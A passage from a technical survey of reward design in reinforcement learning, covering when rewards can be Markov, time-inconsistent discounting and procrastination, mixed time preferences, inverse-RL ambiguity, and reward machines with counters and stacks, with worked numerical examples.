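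Pitis also assumes that earlier history does not affect preferences between prospects. A designer can always make this true by enlarging the state. Two histories share an enlarged state if they end in the same original state and leave the designer with the same ranking of future policies. But there may be infinitely many enlarged states, even if the environment has only a few original ones.

The multiplier in Pitis's formula depends on the state and action, and it can exceed 1. Suppose the high path on the cliff is slippery, so an agent trying to stay there falls to the middle half the time, and each step on the path earns 25 with a multiplier of 1.2. If the agent keeps trying to stay high, and jumps down to the low path as soon as it falls to the middle, its utility U satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. The agent's rewards would grow without limit if it never fell,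 but the probability of never falling is 0.

Older arguments in economics concluded that the multiplier can't exceed 1, since otherwise repeating one action forever would make utilities grow without bound. Pitis replies that the repetition may be impossible. In chess, for example, White can't play the same pawn move forever, so a player needs no preference about a game in which that happens. I find no answer to this objection in the axioms, so the upper limit on the multiplier in the Markov Reward Theorem looks more like a convention than a requirement of rationality.

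The newest work in this line, Pitis's *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), instead loosens independence, applying it to chance events in the environment but not to the agent's own random choices. Under J, a random choice is worth the weighted average of its options. Pitis argues that being able to choose can be worth more than having the same lottery imposed, and adds axioms under which the extra value equals the entropy of the choice (a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its probabilities) divided by a number β, which is higher for agents that favor the best action more strongly.

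With multipliers above 1, this bonus can make the value grow without limit. In Pitis's example, a safe action earns 10 with a multiplier of 0.5, and a risky one earns −25 with a multiplier of 2. Without the bonus, always taking the safe action is worth 20, and taking the risky action once first would be worth only −25 + 2 × 20 = 15. But if β is below about 0.38, the bonus pushes the value past 25, and from there each risky action raises it further. The seventh axiom from 2019, with a technical condition, rules such cases out.

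### Where the two counterexamples go wrong

The axioms show that Abel and colleagues' two main counterexamples fail for different reasons. The one with the unreachable state violates the assumption that policies matter only through their outcomes, so Bowling and colleagues exclude it before applying any axiom. Pitis's fifth axiom also excludes it.

The day-and-night task respects that assumption but violates Temporal γ-Indifference. After A by day, the designer wants B by night. Putting "A by day" in front only multiplies the difference between the two night actions by a number that isn't negative, so B by night must be better on its own as well. But after B by day the designer wants A, and by the same reasoning A by night must be better on its own. Both can't be true. (Bowling and colleagues' explanation uses only one of the two daytime actions, but the contradiction needs both.)

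### What happened and what might have happened

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, objects to taking preferences over trajectories as the starting point, because people often consider what might have happened when they judge a trajectory. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a road without looking, and no car comes. The run went perfectly, but someone who considers that a car might have come could judge it badly. It is therefore unclear whether people's preferences over trajectories satisfy independence, or whether they even rank two trajectories consistently. Prospects avoid this problem because none of their uncertainty has been resolved yet.

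Bowling and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They suggest that the best way to continue after a given history should not depend on other histories that didn't happen. This principle follows from independence, and they think it is much harder to reject than independence itself.

The disagreement matters less for the robot than it may seem. A lottery over histories includes the runs in which a car comes, so a robot that maximises expected utility will look before crossing if accidents are bad enough. Such a utility can't capture a designer's objection to the risk itself, beyond the harm it causes, when the history doesn't show how busy the road was. With prospects, the reward belongs to an action in a known environment, so it can penalise recklessness.

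But Pitis admits that there is no obvious way to elicit preferences over prospects, and imagines a designer choosing without knowing which state the agent will be in. Preferences over histories are easier to elicit, because people can watch two recorded runs and say which they prefer. Histories also make more sense for a goal that should carry over to new environments, since a prospect includes the environment's probabilities.

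### The agent's observations and the designer's

Whether a reward is Markov also depends on whose observations make up the history. In the basic version of the theorem, the preferences concern what the agent observes and does, so the agent could compute its own reward. Bowling and colleagues call goals of this kind subjective. With objective goals, a designer has preferences over the designer's own observations and sends the agent a reward.

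For example, the owner of the robot vacuum may notice dirt that its sensors miss. The theorem still holds, but the reward is Markov in what the owner observes, so two steps with identical sensor readings can earn different rewards.

The designer's observations can also include a memory of the task, such as whether a robot has already picked up the coffee. A goal that violates the fifth axiom on the agent's observations may then satisfy it on the designer's observations. This makes the reward hypothesis easier to defend, but an agent without the same memory may be unable to act well on the rewards it receives.

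In Bowling and colleagues' version, the designer also applies the discount before sending the reward. If γ is 0.9 throughout, an event that earns 1 on the first step earns 0.9 on the second, so the signal the agent receives is not stationary even though the designer's reward function is. They mention that the designer could instead send the reward and the discount separately, which would avoid this.

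## Deadlines, changing discount rates and mixed time preferences

Some goals depend on how much time has passed. If a car has to reach an exit by step 20, the best action in a given place depends on how many steps remain.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a car sits in a queue nine slots from its exit. At each step it can stay in the queue, which moves it forward half the time, or try to overtake, which works 80% of the time and causes a crash 10% of the time. If the car is one slot away with one step remaining, it should overtake, since an 80% chance beats a 50% chance. With two steps remaining, it should stay in the queue first and overtake only if it hasn't moved. That succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, while trying to overtake at both steps, if needed, succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88.

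No stationary policy can do both, so no Markov reward on the car's position expresses the goal. The repair is to add the number of remaining steps, k, to the state. With a reward of 1 for reaching the exit in time and no discounting, the best values satisfy v(s, 0) = 0 and

v(s, k) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) · [R(s,a,s′) + v(s′, k−1)].

The agent can solve the problem for one remaining step, then two, and so on. A deadline of 20 steps multiplies the number of states by about 20, which gives far fewer states than storing whole histories would.

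Pardo and colleagues found that a standard learning algorithm performed better and more reliably on 19 simulated control tasks when it received the remaining time as an input. A one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, to gain distance. This is good behaviour only if the time limit is part of the goal. Designers often cut runs short just to give the agent more varied experience. In that case, Pardo and colleagues leave out the remaining time and have the agent estimate the reward it would have earned after the cut-off. A robot trained this way on 200-step runs learned to hop for at least a million steps.

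Deadlines can also start at an event. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds resettable clocks to reward machines, finite-state machines that track the stage of a task and give rewards accordingly. In one example, a taxi must pick up its passenger by time 14. The state stays finite because all clock readings above the largest number in the rules have the same effect. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), language models negotiating against a time limit do better when told the remaining seconds at every turn than when told only the total at the start.

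A deadline is an extreme case of a discount that changes over time, since a discount of 0 at step 20 removes all later rewards from the total. In *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Allen (2025) let rewards, transition probabilities and discounts depend on the step. They prove that a deterministic optimal policy still exists, but it may need a different rule for each step.

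### Work and play

A clock can matter even when nothing in the task mentions time. Pitis's 2023 paper describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares little about future play. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding up the two discounted sums:

| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
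|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play on the first day and work after that. On the first day, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Seen from the first day, play on the second day is worth 0.25 and work 0.27, and after that play loses value faster than work does. But if the agent makes a new plan on the second day, that day becomes the first, and play is worth 0.5 again. An agent that replans every day therefore plays every day, intending to start work the next day, and ends up following the worst plan in the table.

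No stationary reward makes the best plan uniquely optimal. The plan uses both actions in the only state, but under any stationary reward, some stationary deterministic policy, which always takes the same action there, is optimal. This remains true if the discount depends on the action, as the preference axioms allow.

### Why the discount factors must agree

Pitis proves that this problem is general. The objectives may belong to one person or to several, and each satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. So does the combined preference, which must also meet these conditions:

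- Dynamic consistency, as in Pitis's 2019 axioms: acting today doesn't change how plans for tomorrow rank. Each separate objective must satisfy this too.
- Pareto indifference: if every objective is indifferent between two options, so is the combined preference.
- Unrestricted domain: the method of combining works for any set of objectives that satisfy the axioms.
- Sensitivity: each objective can make a difference to the result.

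The procrastinator violates dynamic consistency. On the first day it ranks "play, then work forever" above "play twice, then work forever", but after one day of play it reverses that ranking.

To see why the conditions conflict, take two objectives with discounts γ₁ and γ₂, and two plans for what to do after today's action. Let D₁ and D₂ be the first plan's advantage over the second under each objective, as judged tomorrow. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, Pareto indifference makes the combined value a weighted sum with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. Today's difference between the plans is therefore w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂. But dynamic consistency gives the combined preference its own discount γ, so the same difference must equal γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

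The two expressions must agree for every pair of plans. If only the first objective is indifferent between the plans, then D₁ = 0 and γ₂ = γ. If only the second is indifferent, then γ₁ = γ. Sensitivity ensures that neither weight is 0. Pitis constructs such pairs by randomizing between two plans, with probabilities chosen so that one objective is indifferent between the mixture and a third plan. All the discounts must therefore be equal, which contradicts unrestricted domain. The impossibility would disappear if there were one correct time preference that every objective should use, but Pitis leaves open whether there is.

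### Weights that change over time

Pitis's repair is to let the weights depend on history. The same two expressions then agree if each weight is multiplied by its objective's discount after every step and divided by the combined discount:

new wᵢ = wᵢ · γᵢ / γ.

This adds one number per objective to the state. If γ is 0.9 for the procrastinator, the weight on work stays at 1 and the weight on play falls to 5/9 after a day, so play is worth 0.28 and work 0.3. The agent works from the second day on, as it planned. A different γ would rescale both weights equally, so it would not change the agent's choice here. The choice of γ does matter when comparing different histories, and Pitis regards it as an unsettled ethical question.

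The same thing happens when two people want exactly the same rewards. In an example from Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. Expanding it costs each of them $1 million in the year they do it, and then each earns $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Alice would like to expand at once and Bob never would. The sum of their values is 13 if they expand at once and 13.5 if they never do, but 14.11 if they wait exactly two years. An agent without a clock can reach 13.67 by expanding with probability 1/4 each year. (The paper attaches the 1/4 to waiting, which would give only 13.25.)

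Bahmani and colleagues prove that some optimal policy needs only the state and a step counter, and that the counter can eventually stop. The impatient person's weight shrinks relative to the patient person's, so after enough steps the agent can do what is best for the patient person and use the impatient person's preferences only to break ties. An efficient algorithm finds this policy if the discount factors aren't too close together. Finding the best policy without a counter, a stationary policy, is NP-hard, and its result can be worse.

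### How long a plan should bind

Under Pitis's repair, the first day's preferences govern every later day. That may be acceptable for a week of work, but it is much less so for an agent that serves several generations. Pitis suggests two compromises, and both give up some dynamic consistency.

The first is N-step commitment, which resets the weights every N steps. The procrastinator then plays once every N days. With N = 10, its plan is worth 3.04 on the first day, which is less than 3.20 but more than the 3.00 from always working. The drawback is that only the preferences from the window's first day count until the next reset.

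The second, historical discounting, mixes the updated weight with the current generation's starting weight:

new wᵢ = η · (wᵢ · γᵢ / γ) + (1 − η) · starting wᵢ.

The agent keeps its first plan forever if η = 1 and makes a new plan at every step if η = 0. In the original example, again with γ = 0.9, any η above 0.9 makes the agent play for one day and then work forever. Pitis also tries a version in which the agent gradually comes to value play only once every ten days. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days, and then plays every tenth day. The first day's value is 3.105, compared with 3.200 under full commitment and 2.635 with no commitment. Historical discounting seems the better compromise, because old preferences fade gradually and the agent can still adapt. But the agent will eventually abandon a plan that its earlier self wanted it to keep.

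### Hyperbolic discounting

A single objective can cause the same trouble if its discounting isn't exponential. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. Many people would take $1 million now over $1.1 million tomorrow, but many would wait the extra day if the choice were between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366.

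Exponential discounting must treat the two choices alike because it shrinks a reward by the same factor for each day of delay. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies a reward at delay t by 1/(1 + kt), where k is positive. If k = 1 and t is in days, the first day of delay halves a reward, while the 366th shrinks it by less than 0.3%. This curve fits data from experiments on humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons better than an exponential one.

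Hyperbolic discounting may be justified when a promised reward has a fixed but unknown risk of disappearing at each step. If the agent knew the risk, it should discount exponentially. Since it doesn't, it should average γ^t over the possible discount factors γ, and the average over all γ between 0 and 1 is 1/(1 + t). A hyperbolic discounter is therefore like a large group of people who want the same rewards but have different discount factors.

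This argument doesn't justify changing one's mind on day 365, though. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, note that the expected risk falls the longer the reward remains available. An agent that has waited a year should therefore have become more patient and still prefer to wait the extra day. Restarting the discount curve each day ignores the evidence that the reward has lasted this long.

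### Committing or re-planning

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses a gym example to distinguish three kinds of policy. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16, and the benefit one step later is 30. The agent can go home instead of buying or exercising, for a reward of 0. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. After the agent buys the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

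A resolute agent sticks to its first plan and exercises. A naïve agent buys the membership but goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would go home, so it doesn't buy the membership. Only exponential discounting guarantees consistent preferences, and under it all three agents behave the same way.

Only the resolute agent may need to track time, because it may have to take different actions in the same state at different times. The other two can always use stationary policies if every run ends within a fixed number of steps. A sophisticated agent can still procrastinate. In Pitis's example, a sophisticated agent without memory would play every day, because working today would not make it work tomorrow.

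For a designer with one fixed objective, the resolute policy is the natural choice, and a reward that depends on the state and the time can express it. The other two are more useful as models of people. Economists have studied sophisticated savers for decades, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes the finding that they save too little by the standard of exponential discounting.

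### Learning with other discount functions

Fedus and colleagues trained an agent to estimate action values for many discount factors and combine them into hyperbolic values. The agent beat a strong baseline on 14 of 19 Atari games. But an agent that learned the same values and acted only on those for one exponential discount factor did about as well, so the gain came from learning the extra values rather than from hyperbolic discounting.

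Their method also uses the same values at every step, so the agent acts as if each step were the first. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, fix this for agents that commit to a plan. If d(t) is the discount at step t, the action values must depend on time:

Q_t(s, a) = R(s, a) + d(t+1)/d(t) · max over a′ of Q_{t+1}(s′, a′),

averaged over the next state s′. In practice, the agent still learns values for several discount factors, but it multiplies the weight on each factor γᵢ by γᵢ^t and rescales, much as in Pitis's repair. The corrected agent did better than the uncorrected one on 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median gain of 18%. It also kept a considerable lead over an uncorrected agent that could see the time, so the clock alone doesn't explain the gain.

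Under hyperbolic discounting, the total reward in an endless task can also be infinite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Moghimi and colleagues therefore assume a known final step, or cap the ratio d(t+1)/d(t) below 1 so that the discounting eventually becomes exponential.

Other methods learn the sophisticated policy. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) closely matches the exact solution of a tracking problem. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) does the same for a standard problem of how much to spend and invest under hyperbolic discounting, with errors several orders of magnitude smaller than those of competing methods. Both problems have known solutions, so these results show that the methods work but not how well they scale.

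### Inferring what people want

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain someone's behaviour. Most methods assume exponential discounting. Suppose such a method, with γ = 0.9, is applied to the gym member's decision to go home. At that discount, exercising would be worth −16 + 27 = 11, so the method would wrongly infer that the member cares much less about fitness, or dislikes exercise much more, than they really do.

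Knowing the member's true discount function isn't enough to fix this. If exercising gave a reward of −1 and no later benefit, it would still be worth −1 to the member, who would behave the same way. But an assistant that plans with γ = 0.9 should recommend exercise under the original reward and going home under this one. Watching the member make this choice, however many times, can't show which reward is correct.

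Skalse and Abate prove that, in tasks of bounded length, this ambiguity is nearly universal for noisy versions of all three kinds of agent. It arises whenever the person's discount for the first step of delay differs from the assistant's γ and some action affects the chance of reaching some later state. For any true reward, another reward then produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies at the assistant's discount. Schultheis and colleagues can estimate the discount function from decisions, but that does not remove the ambiguity.

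Building an assistant also requires knowing which of a person's conflicting preferences it should serve. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that an AI adviser could help people correct their inconsistencies. For the gym member, that requires deciding whether the mistake was buying the membership or going home, but the member's behaviour is consistent with either answer.

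## Reward machines for goals that depend on history

Suppose a robot should fetch coffee and then take it to the office. It starts in a hallway between the coffee room and the office, and delivering the coffee earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. In the hallway, the robot should head for the coffee room if it has no coffee and for the office if it does. If the state is only the robot's location, a stationary deterministic policy makes the same move in the hallway every time, so the robot never delivers the coffee.

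A robot that chooses its direction in the hallway by tossing a fair coin will eventually deliver the coffee. At γ = 0.9 its expected return is 0.57, and no stationary policy based only on location does better. A robot that remembers whether it has coffee delivers on its third move, for a return of 0.81. The reward must also depend on whether the robot has coffee.

### Rewards on whole histories

Researchers in automated planning studied history-dependent goals well before reinforcement learning researchers did. They used decision processes with non-Markovian rewards, which are MDPs except that the reward at each step may depend on the whole sequence of states so far, R(s_0, …, s_t). *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours.

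The simplest example from Thiébaux and colleagues has two states and rewards the agent only the first time it reaches the second one. If the state also records whether the agent has been there before, the result is an ordinary MDP with four states, only one of which gives a reward. They call an enlarged MDP equivalent to the original process if its transitions have the same probabilities and its rewards match along every possible run, so solving one also solves the other.

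Building the enlarged state by hand can be difficult. *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) compares two ways of automating it. In both, the designer uses a temporal logic about the past, with operators such as "previously" and "since", to describe which histories to reward. For example, a formula can describe histories in which the agent reaches a goal within k steps of a request.

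The algorithm they had published a year earlier finds the smallest equivalent MDP. But it lists every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables describing the world. The newer algorithm never lists the states, and instead adds true-or-false variables that track parts of the formula. The resulting MDP is larger than necessary, but the planner can ignore any history that turns out not to matter. If bad weather makes a delivery too risky to attempt, the planner doesn't need to track when the customer placed the order.

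### A machine for the coffee task

These planners start with a model of the environment, which a reinforcement learning agent usually lacks. But somebody has to program the agent's reward, and Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, saw little reason to hide the structure of that program from the agent. They introduced the reward machine, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, later defined more cleanly. In its simple form, it consists of:

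- a finite set U of machine states, with a start state u₀ and possibly some final states that end the run
- a transition function δ_u(u, σ), which gives the next machine state if the machine is in state u and the set of events σ has just occurred
- a reward function δ_r(u, σ), which gives the reward for that step.

A labelling function L connects the machine to the environment by mapping each transition (s, a, s′) to the set of events that occur in it, such as "coffee" or "office". In the general form, each machine state has its own Markov reward function over transitions, so the reward can also depend on details that the events don't include, such as how much force a robot uses.

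The coffee task needs two machine states and a final one:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee (u₀) | coffee | Has coffee (u₁) | 0 |
| No coffee (u₀) | anything else | No coffee (u₀) | 0 |
| Has coffee (u₁) | office | Finished | 1 |
| Has coffee (u₁) | anything else | Has coffee (u₁) | 0 |

Suppose the robot goes to the office first, finds that it has nothing to deliver, and then does the task properly:

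| Step | Move | Event | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hallway to office | office | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | Office to hallway | none | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | Hallway to coffee room | coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | Coffee room to hallway | none | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | Hallway to office | office | u₁ → finished | 1 |

The robot makes the same move in steps 1 and 5 but earns 0 the first time and 1 the second. The reward is therefore not Markov on locations. It is Markov on pairs (s, u) of location and machine state, because the two moves start from different pairs. The transition probabilities on pairs are

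P(s′,u′ | s,u,a) = P(s′|s,a) if u′ = δ_u(u, L(s,a,s′)), and 0 otherwise.

This larger MDP is called the product of the environment and the machine. It is a case of state augmentation in which the summary z is the machine state, so some stationary deterministic policy on the pairs is optimal. The Bellman equation gives optimal values of 1 in the hallway with coffee, 0.9 in the coffee room with coffee, and 0.81 in the hallway without it. The agent must see the machine state as well as its location, or it will have to guess in the hallway whether it has coffee.

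With small changes, the machine can express other tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) describes a robot that should bring coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it. Two machine states, "request pending" and "no request", are enough to reward this behavior.

A reward machine with three states can even express the day-and-night task, which no Markov reward can. It records the agent's last action, if any, and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent switches actions. The two desired policies switch at every step and receive the maximum reward, while "always A" and "always B" receive none.

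### Q-learning and counterfactual experience

Any algorithm for MDPs works on the product. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate Q(s,u,a) of the return from taking action a in location s and machine state u. After each step, it moves this estimate part of the way towards

δ_r(u, σ) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, u′, a′).

The estimates converge to the best values if the agent keeps trying every action in every pair. But this is slow, because the robot has to learn its way around the building twice, once without coffee and once with it.

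Counterfactual experience avoids this repetition. Where a move takes the robot doesn't depend on the machine state, so the agent can work out what the same move would have earned in any other machine state. After every action, it does the following:

1. Observe the new location s′ and the events σ.
2. For every machine state ū, including those the machine is not in, look up the reward δ_r(ū, σ) and the next machine state δ_u(ū, σ).
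3. Update Q(s, ū, a) as if the machine had been in ū.

In the run above, the robot's first move takes it to the office without coffee and earns no reward. When the robot replays this move as if the reward machine were in u₁, the move earns a reward of 1 and finishes the task. This lets the robot learn something about delivering coffee before it has picked any up.

Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy, because each replayed transition occurs with the correct probability. This requires the environment to behave the same way in every machine state. If a full cup slowed the robot down, s would have to include whether the cup is full.

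The original algorithm, QRM, keeps a separate set of estimates for each machine state. When the estimates are stored in tables, QRM makes the same updates as counterfactual experience. With neural networks, QRM needs one network per machine state. The newer version feeds the machine state into a single network, which is much easier to program.

### Subtasks and reward shaping

Toro Icarte and colleagues also describe a hierarchical method, which turns each possible change of machine state into a subtask. For the coffee task, the useful subtasks are "get coffee" and "reach the office". Each subtask has its own policy, which receives a bonus for causing the subtask's change and may receive a penalty for causing a different one. A higher-level policy chooses a new subtask whenever the machine state changes. The agent learns the policies for all the subtasks at once from the same experience.

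This method's weakness is that each subtask's policy is trained to finish as soon as possible, regardless of what comes next. Suppose one coffee room is 2 steps from the robot and 10 from the office, while another is 4 steps from the robot and 3 from the office. The policy for "get coffee" sends the robot to the nearer room, so the delivery takes 12 steps instead of 7. The higher-level policy can't correct this, because it can choose "get coffee" but not which room to use.

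Automatic reward shaping gives the agent some reward before it completes the task. For any function Φ of the state, adding γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, provided all final states have the same Φ. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute Φ from the reward machine alone. They calculate the value v(u) of each machine state u, assuming the agent can make any event happen at will, and set Φ = −v(u).

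For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, v is 0.9 without coffee and 1 with it. A step that doesn't change the machine state therefore earns an extra 0.09 without coffee and 0.1 with it. This difference is meant to encourage the robot to fetch coffee. Fetching the coffee earns nothing extra, and delivering it earns an extra 1.

The discounted extras add up to 0.9 in every run from the start (0, 0.09 and 0.81 for the three-move delivery), so they can't change which policy is best. But they can mislead an agent that is still learning. In the full version of the task, the office contains decorations, and breaking one ends the run. A robot that breaks one before fetching coffee collects the whole 0.9 immediately, and at first it may not have found anything better.

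### What the first experiments found

In their 2018 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues tested QRM on an office grid with four tasks and on a Minecraft-like grid with ten, such as collecting wood and iron and then building a bridge. QRM quickly learned to do all four office tasks optimally. Hierarchical methods learned worse policies on both grids, and ordinary Q-learning on the product did not find an optimal policy for the office within the 50,000 steps allowed.

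The 2020 paper added the newer methods and harder environments, including a simulated running robot with six joints. Counterfactual experience reached the best policies in all but one experiment. The hierarchical method usually learned faster at first but ended up with worse policies. Shaping helped Q-learning and counterfactual experience on the grids, but not in the continuous environments.

In one task, the running robot had to go back and forth between two points, with a reward of 1,000 for each lap. With counterfactual experience, it learned to slow down before turning and completed nine laps in 1,000 steps. With the hierarchical method, it completed about six, because it ran at full speed until it reached each point and then overshot. A standard algorithm on the product was still no better than random after 30 million steps, which took over three days of computation.

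Toro Icarte and colleagues designed a second task to favour the hierarchical method. The robot had to pass a series of checkpoints, and only the last one earned the large reward. Counterfactual experience, which replays a move for other machine states, rarely finds a reward in this task, whereas the hierarchical method receives a bonus for some subtask at every checkpoint. The hierarchical robot reached the end in under 90 steps. The robot using counterfactual experience needed about 120 in its better runs and was unreliable.

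Both methods also need more computation per step than ordinary Q-learning. Counterfactual experience makes one update for every machine state, and the hierarchical method makes one for every possible change of machine state.

### Learning from fewer steps

Counterfactual experience lets the agent learn more from each move, but it doesn't help the agent decide where to explore. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, address this with QR-Max. It extends R-Max, an older algorithm that learns a model of the environment and plans with it. R-Max makes the agent explore by treating an action in a given state as leading to the highest possible reward until the agent has tried it there often enough.

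On the product, R-Max has to try each action in each location many times, separately for every machine state. QR-Max uses the fact that the transition probabilities split into two factors:

P(s′,u′ | s,u,a) = P(s′|s,a) · P(u′ | u,s′).

The first factor describes the environment and the second describes the machine, and QR-Max learns them separately. With 100 locations, 4 actions, 5 machine states and 39 tries per action (the number Trapasso and colleagues use), R-Max needs up to 100 × 4 × 5 × 39 = 78,000 tries. QR-Max needs 100 × 4 × 39 = 15,600 for the environment. If the machine is deterministic, learning it takes only one observation per combination of location and machine state, which adds at most 500.

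Trapasso and colleagues prove that, with high probability, QR-Max follows a nearly optimal policy on all but a polynomial number of steps. They also measured how many steps several algorithms needed to match an optimal policy, averaged over 10 runs:

| Environment | QR-Max, given the machine's rules | QR-Max | R-Max | QRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 grid | 4,150 | 14,483 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
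| 12 × 9 office | 3,125 | 24,222 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
| 15 × 15 maze | 5,630 | 20,150 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

The comparison between QR-Max and R-Max is the most informative, because the two differ mainly in the factoring. QR-Max needed 3 to 11 times fewer steps than R-Max, mostly less than the "one to two orders of magnitude" in the paper's introduction. The version that knows the machine's rules can also use counterfactual experience, so it did reach that range, with 12 to 87 times fewer steps than R-Max.

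QRM did badly in the maze because of poor exploration, not because of the reward machine. The maze has two coffee machines. Coffee from the nearer one earns a reward of 1 and coffee from the other earns 1,000, and QRM spent millions of steps on the nearer one.

These environments are still small grids, but Trapasso and colleagues also tested a variant for continuous states, which groups similar states into buckets. It came close to the optimum in about 50 episodes, while a standard neural-network learner needed more than 500.

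Other work measures regret, the reward an agent loses while learning compared with an optimal policy. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, study reward machines that change state at random, with probabilities the agent doesn't know at first. The agent maximises its average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. Their algorithm uses the machine's structure and has a better upper bound on regret than algorithms that ignore it. They also prove a lower bound on regret for the problem.

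### Counting without a limit

Some goals need more memory than any finite machine has. Suppose people in the office order any number of coffees, ring a bell, and expect exactly that many to be delivered. No reward machine can correctly reward this task for every possible order. If the machine has n states, at least two of the order counts from 0 to n leave it in the same state when the bell rings. From that state, it gives the same rewards for the same deliveries, so it is wrong for at least one of the two counts.

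More generally, a reward machine can distinguish between histories only if regular expressions can. Regular expressions are patterns built from sequences, alternatives and repetition, and they can't compare two counts that can grow without limit.

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding counters that the machine can raise, lower and check for zero. In the main example, the agent must keep visiting a cell marked A until the letter changes to B, and then visit a cell marked C exactly as many times as it saw A. Two machine states, a final state and one counter are enough, since the counter goes up at each A and down at each C. With two counters, such a machine can carry out any computation a computer can.

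But Bester and colleagues focus on runs of limited length, where an ordinary reward machine can do the same job with more states. If a run lasts at most 1,000 steps, a machine with a couple of thousand states can keep count. The counter makes the task much easier to write down, but it doesn't make the product smaller, because the agent still needs to know the counter's value.

### Remembering a path

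A different problem arises when the order of past events matters. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that must find a treasure in a maze and then return by exactly the path it took. The reward machine for this task has a stack, a list that it can change only at the top. On the agent's way in, the machine adds each move to the stack. On the way out, each move must be the opposite of the one on top, which the machine then removes. A machine with a stack can express more than a machine with one counter, but less than a machine with two counters.

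An agent that sees the whole stack has a lot to learn, since ten moves in four directions give over a million possible stacks. But it needs to know only the top item to retrace a path. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also train agents that see only the top k items. An agent that saw only the top item learned the task in mazes with sides of 5, 10 and 20 cells, while an agent that saw the whole stack learned it only in the smallest.

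Varricchione and colleagues also tried machines with counters, which can store the path as one large number. One such agent learned the smallest maze, and another, which also used counterfactual experience, learned none. They attribute this mostly to computing time, because updating the number took so many operations that runs probably hit a time limit. The result therefore reflects the computing time needed to simulate a stack with counters more than how well the agents learn.

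The paper includes a test for when the agent loses nothing by using only the top k items: any two stacks with the same top k items must always have the same value and the same best actions. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The maze fails the test for k = 1 because discounting makes a longer way back worth less, even though the top item always determines the right move on the way out.

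### Large machines and undetected events

Even a finite machine can become too large to be useful. If a robot may deliver several items in any order, the machine has to track which ones it has delivered. Counting the final state, that takes 4 machine states for coffee and mail and 1,024 for ten items. With ten items and 100 locations, the product has about 100,000 pairs of location and machine state, and counterfactual experience makes about 1,000 updates per step.

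A reward machine also works only if something can detect its events. On a grid, the labelling function just checks the robot's location. With camera images, someone has to write or train a detector for events such as "coffee", and one missed event can leave the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the run.

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, avoid a separate labelling function by writing the machine's transition conditions as formulas about the raw observations. Their method matches the results of ordinary reward machines. Formulas suit observations such as coordinates and speeds, but it is hard to imagine writing one for "coffee" in terms of pixels. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, instead detect the events with a model trained on images and text. Because the model makes mistakes, they track a probability for each machine state.

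## Learning a history-dependent reward from experience, human comparisons and text

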